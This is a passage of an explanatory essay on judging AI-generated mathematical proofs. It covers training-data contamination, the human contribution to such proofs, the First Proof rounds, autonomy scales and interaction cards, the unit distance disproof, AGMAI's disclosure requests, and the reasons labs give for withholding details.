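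If such precautions work, they rule out copying from the contributor's own solution, but not from a published argument that happens to answer the question. Guruswami and Gopalan's question had never appeared in print, yet Alon's paper answered it. It also matters who has copies of the problems, since OpenAI had asked Epoch to collect 300 questions for FrontierMath. A high score on unpublished problems supports a claim about the system's general ability, but it can't show where the ideas in a particular announced proof came from.

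Questions about users' unpublished work have to go to the lab:

- Does the company train on conversations, uploaded files or work done in its coding tools? Which accounts does this cover, and over what dates?
- Had anyone known to be working on the problem used those products?
- Could the staff who ran the system, or the system itself, see that work?

If the company credibly answers "no" to the first question, the model wasn't trained on user data, though staff might still have heard the idea at a seminar and put it in a prompt. If the answer is "yes", the model could have learned from a user's draft, but that alone doesn't show that it did. Outsiders can't verify either answer without access to the company's records.

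Reasoning logs can show web searches and explicit references, but not what a model learned in training. For the ten Astra results, OpenAI released a model's narration of its thinking process. This is weaker evidence than the original log because it may omit an abandoned search or a known result that led to the next step.

### Human mathematicians also forget their sources

One objection is that human mathematicians can't trace all their ideas either, because they absorb them from lectures, conversations and half-remembered papers. They also build new theorems from old ones. A commenter on Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) pointed out that Andrew Wiles drew on many fields to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians miss earlier work too. Marshall Hall disproved Erdős problem 707 with an offhand example in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it.

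The objection is largely right about capability. Combining ideas from two papers to settle a long-standing question is ordinary research, and Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper behind the non-sofic result, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Still, the result is evidence specifically of an ability to solve problems whose main ingredients are already in print. A mathematician whose problem seems to need a wholly new idea should expect less from the same system.

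The objection is much weaker as a defense against complaints about credit. In remarks published with OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, the mathematician Melanie Wood noted that the AI's paper did not properly cite closely related ideas. If a human author left out such work, she wrote, colleagues would assume the author hadn't known about it, because mathematicians are expected to cite whatever influenced them. Readers can't make that assumption about a model that is in some sense "familiar" with all the previous work.

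Miller and his collaborator deserve credit for the argument because they published it in 2016, even if Astra worked it out independently. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, asks mathematicians who use AI to look actively for the sources of a result and to say openly when they can't attribute it satisfactorily.

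Labs can't fairly be expected to find every forgotten remark when human authors don't, but they can search before they announce a result. Feng and colleagues held back their individual results until they had searched the literature and consulted outside experts. Meanwhile, others independently solved some of the same problems. Internal logs showed that Aletheia had found the counterexample to problem 397 first, but the team was content to give up priority.

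## Establishing what people contributed

An AI proof can draw on the work of the people who ran the system, as well as on the literature. Labs often call AI proofs autonomous, which means that the system can do the mathematics without an expert's help. To test this capability claim, a reader needs to know what people did at each stage, from choosing the problem to writing the paper.

| What people did | Effect on a claim of autonomy |
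|---|---|
| Chose the problem | None on a claim to have proved the theorem |
| Worded it | None, unless the wording gives away the answer or the method |
| Supplied a lemma or strategy | Weakens it, often decisively |
| Decided which line to continue | Weakens it if the decision took expertise |
| Picked the best output | Weakens it if someone had to judge the mathematics |
| Repaired the proof | Weakens it, unless the repair was routine |
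| Wrote it up | None |

Doctoral students often get a problem from an adviser and still earn the credit for solving it, so an AI system's credit for a proof isn't reduced when people choose the problem. Their choice does limit the broader claim that the system did the research. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *First Proof* that most of the important work in modern mathematics is figuring out what the question is and building a framework in which someone can answer it.

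The wording of a problem matters when it reveals the answer. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asked whether a certain kind of mathematical structure exists. It does, but one of the four AI systems tried to prove that it doesn't, and the referees rejected its solution. If the problem had begun "Prove that there is", the wording would at least have revealed which answer to prove.

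Even a very short strategy can decide the outcome. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 used number fields (enlarged versions of the rational numbers) to answer a question about points in the plane. Most experts had believed the conjecture. If a mathematician had typed "look for a counterexample using number fields", they would have given the system much of what made the proof surprising.

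People can also steer a system without contributing any mathematics. Suppose it proposes four ways forward at each of five stages, and only one sequence of choices leads to a proof. Choosing at random would succeed about once in 1,024 tries. An expert who reads the drafts and picks the right one each time, replying only "continue with the second one", makes success about a thousand times more likely. Whether people steered the system in this way is also a question for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, which used thousands of agents.

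Using Lean to pick the best output is harmless, but a specialist who reads ten drafts to find the one correct proof is acting as the system's verifier.

Repairs range from fixing a typo to finishing the proof. One question in the first batch of First Proof asked whether a certain kind of surface made of flat faces can always be smoothed. In the best AI solutions, the argument worked near each corner, but the pieces did not fit together. Mohammed Abouzaid, who set the question, judged the errors repairable "at the cost of significant computations". If he had done those computations, the finished proof would have been a collaboration.

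The referees of the second batch judged gaps and errors by whether they were confident that a mathematician in the field could fix them without anyone needing to review the correction. A human repair that meets this standard only slightly weakens a claim that the AI produced the proof on its own.

The timing of advice also matters. If the developers wrote "Consider induction" before they saw the problem, it is part of the scaffold, and every later user gets the same benefit. If someone added it after reading the problem, it is a hint, and the next user will need an expert to supply another.

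### First Proof, February 2026

First Proof began as an attempt to test what AI systems can do "without an expert in the loop". In early February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research, each of which they had already answered with a proof of about five pages or less. They posted encrypted answers online and let anyone try the questions before they released the key on February 13. Scientific American reported that the rules disallowed human mathematical input or prodding, but the organizers had no way to enforce this. They said participants should ideally share complete transcripts, and they did not grade the submissions.

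Before the release, the organizers tested two public models, Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, using two general prompts, one of which discouraged web searches. They chose not to discuss the questions with the models, although they expected discussion to produce better answers. Each question's contributor commented on the best answer to it, and only the answers to questions 9 and 10 were correct.

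Both successes closely resembled published work. Question 9 was a variant of a theorem that its contributor had published in 2024. The answer to question 10 was more efficient than the contributor's own, but she found its main idea in an existing paper. Some of the other answers to question 9 were wrong, so even in this test someone had to identify the correct one.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on February 14. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of them (2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. Within a week the company withdrew its claim about problem 2 after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives an estimate of at least five, with several other attempts still under review.

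The company described its human supervision as "limited" and listed four kinds:

- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.
- After getting feedback from experts, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs.
- They passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style.
- For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts by their own judgment.

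Asking the model for clearer writing does little to weaken the claim that it found a proof itself. Sending it back to a promising strategy is steering, even if the model thought of the strategy, and staff who choose among its attempts by hand are doing part of the verification. OpenAI did not say which problems had received which kind of help, so readers can't tell whether any particular proof was produced without such help. The company later added an appendix of prompts that "aim to simulate our manual interactions", not the transcripts the organizers had asked for.

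The model was also still in training, according to the OpenAI researcher James Lee. He said it could already solve problems 9 and 10 when he first tried it, the same two that public models had solved in the organizers' test. OpenAI estimates that it solved at least three more over the following days. The model received more training and more human help in the same week, so we can't tell from the submission how much each contributed to the extra three.

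OpenAI acknowledged these problems. Pachocki called the work a side-sprint and wrote that "the methodology we employed leaves a lot to be desired", according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, asked Scientific American, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" The submission is reasonable evidence that the model, with some expert attention, could prove several research lemmas that public models could not, but weak evidence about what it could do alone.

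### The later rounds

The organizers responded by running the tests themselves. They describe the AI systems' autonomy as "not verified" in the first batch and "near-guaranteed" in the second. For the second batch, tested between May 28 and June 1, 2026, they gave each system a file of ten problems and 24 hours to return its solutions, with no further interaction. Every system had to use publicly available models, and its developers had to let First Proof publish the code, outputs and logs.

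The organizers still did some work on the submissions, such as fixing minor formatting errors that stopped a document from compiling. They also published the prompt that OpenAI had supplied for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The prompt's instructions were to work very hard, to prove or carefully cite every intermediate statement, and to organize the proof into lemmas. The same text went with all ten problems, so it could not contain a hint about any of them.

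The third batch took place in October under similar rules. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), each system again got one attempt per question, and about 30 referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. First Proof (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, an academic team's scaffold that uses Astra and other models, solved nine for $1,888. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the scaffold MerLean solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three and declined to answer five, and Humanize, which ran on the open model Kimi K3, solved none.

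These results support a much stronger claim of autonomy than OpenAI's February submission, although the problems were different, so comparing the scores directly would mean little. A mathematician with a similar problem can run the published code and expect roughly similar help. The referees also graded the systems' own writing and often found it poor. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative scores for exposition. When people write up an AI's proof, the claim that the AI discovered it still stands, but the paper no longer shows how well the system explains itself.

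The rules admit only public models, so they exclude the unreleased ones behind many of the best-known announcements. For those models, readers depend on what the lab reports.

### Scales and interaction cards

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) on Google DeepMind's Aletheia team propose a standard way to report what people contributed. Their scheme has one scale for autonomy and another for mathematical significance, and they compare it to the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars.

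| Autonomy | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People produced the core mathematics; the AI did minor or auxiliary work |
| C, collaboration | Both contributed something essential |
| A, essentially autonomous | The AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention |

| Significance | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty, suitable for a contest or a student exercise |
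| 1 | New, but not enough for a research paper |
| 2 | Publishable in a respectable journal |
| 3 | A major advance, of the kind found in the top five general journals |
| 4 | A landmark of generational importance |

With separate scales, a lab can't use a high score on one to suggest a high score on the other. Most of Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problems rate A0, because the agent found them alone but the mathematics was slight. The team gives A2 to a paper that calculates *eigenweights*, certain constants in arithmetic geometry. People posed the questions and wrote the paper, and Aletheia supplied all the mathematics. Level 2 covers nearly everything that professional mathematicians publish, so Feng and colleagues warn that an A2 does not mean AI has reached the level of human mathematicians.

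The autonomy scale depends heavily on the word "essential". Feng and colleagues put a result in H if a conversation with an AI merely inspired a person to find the key idea, even if the research would not have happened without that conversation. Someone else could reasonably call that a collaboration. The middle level is also very wide, since it would include both a proof that needed one decisive hint and a project in which people did nearly half of the work.

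The team therefore adds a *human–AI interaction card*, which lists the main exchanges in order and links to the raw prompts and outputs. The card below restates the team's card for a paper that grew out of Erdős problem 1051, which concerns whether certain rapidly converging infinite sums are irrational.

| Who | Contribution |
|---|---|
| People | Gave Aletheia the problem as Erdős and Graham had stated it in 1980, for sums involving products of two neighboring terms, aₙaₙ₊₁ |
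| Aletheia | Solved it correctly |
| People | Stated and proved a version for products of d consecutive terms, then asked for a "meaningful, interesting generalization" |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Proposed raising each term in the product to its own power, with a non-rigorous argument |
| People | Weakened one of the assumptions, completed a rigorous proof and found examples showing that the result was optimal |
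| Record | Raw prompts and outputs online |

The original solution is rated A1 and the finished paper C2. A headline saying that AI solved an Erdős problem and wrote a research paper about it would merge the two. The card shows that Aletheia solved the first problem alone, and that people proved the general theorem after another model had suggested part of it.

A card's makers decide how complete it is. Feng and colleagues write that their interactions were clean enough for cards to capture, but elsewhere in the paper they call the exchange behind this result "too messy to replicate exactly". The format also leaves out failed attempts. In another project, on systems of interacting particles, Aletheia suggested the strategy and two mathematicians worked out the proof. They had given the same prompt to other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful, but this appears in a footnote to the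 paper and not on the card. The raw record is therefore the most valuable part, and for results rated C or A, the team suggests publishing at least the prompts and outputs that contain the essential new ideas.

Other scales define the top level differently. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine learning, the top level is Level 4, "AI as Research Associate". The agent runs experiments without waiting for instructions, but it follows a person's research plan, and the person periodically inspects its reports and corrects its course. If those corrections were essential, the Aletheia team would call the result a collaboration. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an openly released mathematics model, uses a five-level scale for AI research and development, and the top level requires the AI to choose its own research objectives. The eigenweights paper would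 reach only the fourth level, because people chose the question.

A lab that reports "the highest level of autonomy" should therefore name the scale. *ZGCM-1* also reports that one level could not describe the whole project. It rates operational tasks such as running experiments as high as the fourth level, and the design of the model's architecture at the second. An AI proof may be just as uneven if, for example, the AI searches for the proof autonomously and a human repairs it.

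### The unit distance disproof

The unit distance conjecture shows how much people can do after a discovery without weakening the claim that an AI made it autonomously. A suitably scaled square grid of n points has slightly more than n pairs at distance one. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement has many more, meaning that the maximum grows more slowly than n¹⁺ᵟ for every fixed δ above zero.

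On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this by constructing sets of points with at least n¹⁺ᵟ such pairs for some fixed δ. The company described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model without a scaffold for searching through proof strategies. Staff had run it on a collection of Erdős problems, and it produced a proof for this one.

Nine mathematicians then published a companion paper. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, verified the argument, shortened it, generalized it and related it to earlier work. One of their simplifications shows what this involved. The construction needs a large set U of numbers in a number field that all lie at distance 1 from zero, because moving any point by a member of U gives another point one unit away. The companion paper gives a lower bound for the size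 of U, which in the simplest case is:

|U| ≥ (k + 1)ˢ / h

Here s is the number of *prime ideals* in the construction, which play the role of prime numbers in the field, and k is the highest power of each that the construction allows. The *class number* h measures how far the field is from having unique factorization. The bound holds because there are (k + 1)ˢ ways to choose the powers and the resulting products fall into at most h classes, so some class contains at least (k + 1)ˢ/h of them. Comparing the products within that class gives the members of U.

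The model set k = 1 and made s large, using prime ideals that came from many ordinary prime numbers. This required controlling how all those primes factored in an infinite sequence of number fields. After reading the proof, the mathematician Will Sawin suggested using a single ordinary prime and making k large instead. The model's version was correct, though Alon and colleagues call it "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect.

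The model deserves the credit for refuting the conjecture, but people also strengthened the theorem. The model's proof did not give a value for δ. The companion paper's argument gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and Sawin (2026) raised it to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*.

None of this helped the model find its proof, so the disproof would still rate A on the Aletheia team's scale. That rating depends on what happened before the nine mathematicians saw the argument. The mathematicians write in a footnote that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to improve the exposition. The text they call the AI proof is therefore an edited version of the model's output.

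OpenAI released that text with an abridged version of the model's chain of thought. A passage that Alon and colleagues quote from the reasoning shows the central idea emerging. The model wrote that the best arrangements can always be described with algebraic numbers, though perhaps enormously complicated ones, and that the complications might be a source of counterexamples. It then wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Other choices remain unexplained. Beyond a line in the reasoning about "nuisances", Alon and colleagues could not tell why the model had used one family of number fields when another was simpler to work with.

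The passage is good evidence that the model reached the idea by reasoning and did not simply receive it in the prompt. But the record is abridged, so the missing part could contain a hint, and outsiders can't tell how much people changed when they edited the proof. To confirm the "one shot" claim, outsiders would need the exact prompt and the unedited output.

OpenAI also tested how often its models could solve the problem again with different amounts of inference compute. Such a test can show whether the success was a fluke, and using a fixed prompt can rule out steering during the run. The test can't show how the model would do on other problems, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't even give the number of Erdős problems in the collection that staff tried.

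## What labs have been asked to disclose

In 2026 mathematicians began writing down what they expect a lab to publish along with an AI-generated proof. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) published the most detailed list on September 29. Other documents from that year call for less disclosure or are written more for individual mathematicians than for companies.

### The Advisory Group

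OpenAI began training a new internal model on August 28, 2026. By September 21 the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems besides Navier–Stokes, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The company had to decide how to release the results, and it approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with OpenAI to form an independent group instead and invited others to join, according to the group's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the nine-member group.

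In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Martin Hairer (2026) explains that the original impetus for the group was OpenAI's response to a critical open letter from 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. He writes that the members are unpaid and that nobody else joins their conversations. The institute provides legal, technical and communications support. Apart from confidentiality requirements, the members have signed nothing that limits what they can say publicly.

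The group has no power over any lab. Hairer acknowledges that the companies can ignore its advice or use it for publicity, and that nine people can't represent the full range of mathematicians' opinions. He writes that he joined anyway because mathematicians who refuse to explain how to do better are in a weak position to complain afterwards. A reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had been at all interested.

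The members have different views of the labs. Hairer signed the medallists' letter, while Timothy Gowers declined to. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) also disclosed that OpenAI had given him early access to some models and free use of others, but had never paid him.

Before writing its recommendations, AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received over 600 replies. The survey concerned OpenAI's unpublished results, but the group addressed its advice to every lab likely to have a significant impact on mathematics. AGMAI reports that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and the respondents were self-selected, so the survey is weak evidence of what most mathematicians want.

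### What the group asks for

For each result, AGMAI wants the lab to publish:

- the name of the model;
- the prompts;
- a chain of thought, which the lab may summarize;
- the time taken and the estimated cost of computation;
- an account of how exactly AI came to be used on that problem.

A lab that releases many results at once should include a document that lists them all, explains how it chose the problems and gives the number of comparable problems its models failed to solve.

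With these items, outsiders could answer many of the questions they have had to leave open. The prompts would show whether anyone had typed in a hint. The group also strongly encourages labs to release the model's first outputs, unedited. Such a record would have helped readers of the unit distance disproof.

A lab's account of how it came to use AI on a problem matters because labs don't pick problems at random. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort on September 1, after hearing rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved, according to its write-up, which Woit (2026) quotes in *A Modest Proposal*. Such a rumor gives a lab a reason to keep spending when it might otherwise have stopped, so anyone estimating how the system would do on a problem without one needs to know about the rumor.

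The list still has gaps. A lab could name its model but leave out the scaffold and the verifier. "Time taken" is also ambiguous, since for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run it could mean 88 hours of elapsed time or, if all 10,000 agents worked throughout, 880,000 agent-hours. The group doesn't specify whether the cost should include failed attempts at the same problem. It also doesn't ask outright what the model had trained on, or whether staff picked the best of several outputs by hand.

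The request for failures applies only to bulk releases. A lab that publishes ten proofs on one day should report how many comparable problems its models failed to solve, but it would not have to if it published one proof a week. The lab also decides which problems are comparable. A running record that lists every problem before the models first attempt it would avoid both difficulties.

AGMAI also asks labs to search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found the ideas independently. This would settle complaints like Stephen Miller's about the Astra results without anyone having to prove that the model had copied him. AGMAI also wants labs to have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary mathematical paper, with a friendly introduction and standard terminology.

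The group asks labs to deposit results in scholarly repositories that no lab controls. Each paper should have a permanent identifier, and the repository should record later changes. It also asks labs to formalize proofs as far as possible, following community standards such as the challenge file for the comparator. If full formalization would take too long, labs should state clearly which parts they have formalized.

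AGMAI also wants labs to help pay for the work of understanding their proofs. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026) gives grants and conferences as examples. Existing nonprofit institutions would distribute the money so that the labs don't direct the research. Anthropic instead pays mathematicians to formalize and write up solutions that its models found, Tao told The Observer, so the company chooses who writes the paper. Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026) reports his remarks.

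### When someone understands the proof

These requests apply only to results that the people who prompted the AI don't understand. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI recommends the profession's usual practice of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. That practice has never required mathematicians to report failed problems or computing costs.

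This division makes sense if the aim is human understanding, but it works badly for capability claims. Suppose a system proves a conjecture after failing on 399 others, and the lab pays a specialist to study the proof for a month. Once the specialist understands it, the lab can publish it in the usual way without mentioning the failures. But the system hasn't changed, so a reader who wants to know what it can do still needs the same figures.

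### The request to stop

AGMAI first recommends that labs stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. Its other recommendations address a situation it does not endorse. The group warned that such testing could create a two-tier system in which labs get ahead of everyone else, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

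If labs complied, outsiders could check capability claims much more easily. They could give the same model the same prompt, or try it on problems of their own, and count the failures themselves. But labs would learn later what their models can do, because they would have to wait until release to test them.

Public release would not give everyone equal access, either. OpenAI and Anthropic have each pledged $5 million to a Simons Foundation fund that gives some researchers access to their models. But according to Infobae, the mathematician Ana Caraiani pointed out that institutions in most countries, including Romania, where she was born, can't apply. Hairer said open models are no substitute because they can't compete with the most advanced ones.

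When OpenAI released its 722 papers in October, the Association for Human Mathematics accused the company of overlooking the advisory group's central premise. The association, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, urged other mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It objects to a company doing this research on private models at all, so disclosing every prompt and failure would not have resolved its complaint.

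### Requests from other mathematicians

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* appeared on June 2, before most of the year's largest announcements. It grew out of a September 2025 conference with about 60 participants from ten countries, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Its working group asks mathematicians to include a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure" in their papers, give precise references, provide formal proofs where feasible, and take full responsibility for the correctness of any AI-assisted work.

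These requests mainly concern individual mathematicians. The working group adds that collaborations between mathematicians and industry should meet at least the same standards, which would cover many papers from AI labs. It also objects to press releases and blog posts that announce results but omit the information needed for scientific evaluation. It warns that such announcements misleadingly treat particular mathematical tasks as measures of a commercial product's general reasoning ability. Although this warning concerns capability claims, the declaration does not request failed problems, as AGMAI does.

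One critic, David Bachman, argues in *The Leiden Declaration* that the recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. He agrees that AI developers must deal with missing citations, but says credit for older human work will fade as AI-generated proofs accumulate, however careful the developers are, because mathematicians normally cite only the work they use directly. He also objects to the suggestion that preserving the declaration's values may be worth delaying results. He finds no guidance on what to do with a verified proof too long for anyone to read, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis whose shortest version ran to 10 billion lines.

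Bachman has a point about the recommendations on authorship and peer-reviewed publication, which largely defend existing customs. But his criticism doesn't apply to the request to disclose tools and computing. That custom would be new, since pure mathematicians had little reason to report such things when they worked with paper and a blackboard. The disclosure would be just as useful to someone who wanted AI to advance mathematics as fast as possible.

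The Fields medallists published their letter on September 11, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and Tao (2026) posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists argue that AI companies use mathematical problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians solve problems mainly to gain understanding. They also complain that rushed announcements leave no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work. They don't ask companies to disclose prompts, costs or failures. Gowers agreed with much of the letter but thought it implied that mathematicians who care most about solving problems have the wrong attitude.

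In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that if celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines with enough compute, that is itself a discovery. He may be right, but other people can learn how hard a problem was for a machine only if the lab reports how much compute the solution took.

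In October, Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. None of the ten top recommendations in the center's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) is for labs to disclose how they obtained a proof. The participants concentrated on how the profession should change, and they want more credit for people who turn AI-generated proofs into readable mathematics. They suggest that large collaborations state who did the investigation, validation and writing. They say that authors who don't clearly separate their roles should all understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for it, even if a computer has checked the proof.

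The participants also propose giving less weight to being first to prove a result, particularly when someone could get the argument from AI tools with relatively little work. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, similarly want mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication records. Disputes over who came first would then matter less, but a hiring committee would still need a record of the AI's part, because it can't discount a result that took little work without knowing how the applicant got it.

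The Leiden working group notes that many journals, publishers and professional societies have guidelines on disclosing tools. In January 2023 the preprint server arXiv announced that authors should report significant use of text-generating AI, take responsibility for everything in their papers and not list an AI tool as an author. An author could satisfy a rule like arXiv's by naming the model, which would reveal little about what the model can do. These rules also apply only to submissions, so they don't cover a proof that a company posts only on its own website.

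The table lists the main requests, the people they address and the kind of claim each helps to judge. "Understanding" means human understanding of the mathematics.

| Item | Who asks for it, and from whom | What it mainly helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model or other AI tools | AGMAI, from labs; Leiden and arXiv, from authors | Capability |
| Prompts | AGMAI, from labs | Capability and credit |
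| Summarized chain of thought | AGMAI, from labs | Understanding; some evidence on credit |
| Time taken | AGMAI, from labs | Capability |
| Computing used | AGMAI, from labs; Leiden, from authors | Capability |
| How AI came to be used on the problem | AGMAI, from labs | Capability and credit |
| Comparable problems that failed | AGMAI, from labs making bulk releases | Capability |
| Formal proof | AGMAI, from labs; Leiden, from authors where feasible | Result |
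| Citations of related work | AGMAI and the Fields medallists, from labs; Leiden, from authors | Credit |
| Readable write-up | AGMAI and the Fields medallists, from labs | Understanding |
| People who take responsibility for the paper | Leiden, Harvard CMSA and arXiv, from authors | Result |

### Does a lab owe an explanation at all?

Mathematicians have never had to explain how they came up with a proof. The day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Peter Woit of Columbia University argued in *A Modest Proposal* that AI should change this. He wanted mathematicians to adopt a version of the ethical standards of experimental science. Anyone who uses AI agents would have to publish, with the proof, a detailed explanation of how they used them. For Navier–Stokes, he wanted to know which agents and training data OpenAI had used, and what prompts it had given the agents and when.

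Experimenters have to describe their setup partly so that others can repeat the experiment. Woit concedes that this reason is weaker in mathematics, where people can check the proof instead, and relies on three others. Mathematicians could adopt and improve a method if they knew what it was. A dated record would help settle who had an idea first. And an editor might treat a result differently if the whole method had been to tell an agent to solve the problem.

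The case for disclosure is stronger for the capability claim than for the theorem. A theorem follows from its axioms regardless of how anyone found the proof, but testing a claim about what a system can do requires running the system and counting the results. A lab that announces such a claim is therefore reporting an experiment, and the published proof is one of the results.

Readers of Woit's blog raised several objections. One, who signed as Andrew, argued that a proof a computer can verify is already more reproducible than most mathematical research. He asked what it would mean to reproduce the work of a mathematician who thinks about a problem for years and then gets the answer while putting the bins out. Another reader asked whether someone who disproves a conjecture with a counterexample that everyone can check must also explain how they found it.

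Both objections hold for the result claim. Anyone with the Lean files can repeat the check, and seeing the prompts would not change its outcome. One value in the Leiden text is that understanding a mathematical argument should in principle require no proprietary knowledge or equipment. A clearly written proof from a secret model can meet that standard.

The objections fail for the capability claim because running Lean again rechecks the proof but does not repeat the search that found it. Similarly, a counterexample refutes a conjecture but does not show whether the system that found it could refute another.

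Michael Bussmann, another commenter, doubted that even experimental science meets Woit's standard. Outsiders can seldom repeat an experiment from the published description alone, and nobody can easily rebuild a particle collider. Few people could repeat a search that used $10 million of computing either, even with the prompts and an open model. This is a good argument against requiring exact replication. But Bussmann also notes that physicists describe their detectors in separate technical papers, which other specialists can use to judge a result they can't afford to repeat. A lab could do the same by reporting its system, costs and failures, without releasing the model.

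Bussmann also asked why anyone should demand more of a language model than of a human colleague. People already face such demands when the claim is about ability. Examiners supervise students and forbid outside help. A mathematician who advertised that she could settle most open problems in graph theory for $300 each would have to show more than one solution, since clients would ask how many problems she had failed to solve.

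Readers also know much more about human mathematicians. They can assume that a mathematician has one brain and limited working hours, and can often look up the person's training and earlier work. An AI result might have taken one prompt or 10,000 agents, and the proof can look the same in either case. The extra questions make up for this missing background, so they don't hold machines to a higher standard of proof.

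The comparison with human mathematicians is more persuasive when the question is who deserves credit. Mathematicians don't have to reconstruct every thought that led to a theorem, so labs shouldn't have to either, and they can often give proper credit without publishing a complete log. But dated prompts and access records matter much more when someone disputes where an idea came from, as with Navier–Stokes.

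Labs may not comply with these requests. A commenter on *A Modest Proposal* argued that mathematicians have no leverage, because even a complete academic boycott would barely affect the companies' revenue. First Proof gained some leverage by making access and transparency a condition of entering its second round, as Scientific American reported, but this works only when a company wants to take part. At a Royal Society meeting in late October, mathematicians complained that labs were not keeping their promises to be more transparent, according to Hindustan Times. The meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for further talks with the companies.

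## Why labs withhold details

Labs have publicly explained some of their secrecy, most clearly for the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026. In other cases the explanation comes from critics, who usually suspect a commercial motive. A good reason for withholding one detail may not apply to another. A lab might fairly keep its training method secret, for instance, but that doesn't excuse hiding how many problems its model failed to solve.

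| Reason | Who gives it | What it can justify withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrecy | OpenAI, for raw chains of thought; critics, more broadly | Training methods, scaffold code, raw reasoning |
| Unreleased models | Mostly inferred from what labs do | The model's name, design and release date |
| Races for priority | OpenAI acknowledges racing; critics infer the effect on documentation | A polished paper, for a few weeks |
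| Marketing | Critics | Nothing |
| Security | OpenAI and Anthropic | The finding, the method and the dates |
| Uncertain correctness | OpenAI and the physicists it chose | The manuscript, for a short time |

### Commercial secrecy

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought, citing competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor the model's reasoning. A rival can train its own model on another model's written reasoning, a technique called *distillation*, and gain some of the same skill much more cheaply. A summary is less useful for this because it leaves out most of the steps.

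Distillation takes many examples, so a competitor would gain little from training on the reasoning behind a single proof. That reasoning might still reveal how a lab's agents divide up the work or when they abandon an approach, and a lab can reasonably cut those passages. But a competitor couldn't build anything from the number of problems the system failed to solve, the total cost, or the fact that a mathematician suggested a lemma.

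OpenAI has published some of these figures. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to produce the 372 groups of results it released on October 6, 2026. That is one group for roughly every 11 problems, but not a success rate, because some groups contain only partial progress. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI disclosed these figures before releasing the model, so a lab can evidently share them without revealing its secrets.

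Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, told Scientific American that commercial interest makes people "retreat behind closed doors". One example is that Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish AlphaProof's methods, though this is weak evidence of deliberate secrecy because peer review is slow. DeepMind has since published detailed attempt records for AlphaProof Nexus and Aletheia, including the failures.

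AI companies have generally become less open about their models. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave companies an average score of 40 out of 100 for how much they disclose, down from 58 a year earlier, though its researchers had changed some of the criteria and added new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and still sell models, but IBM has less to lose from disclosure than a lab competing to build the strongest model.

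### Unreleased models

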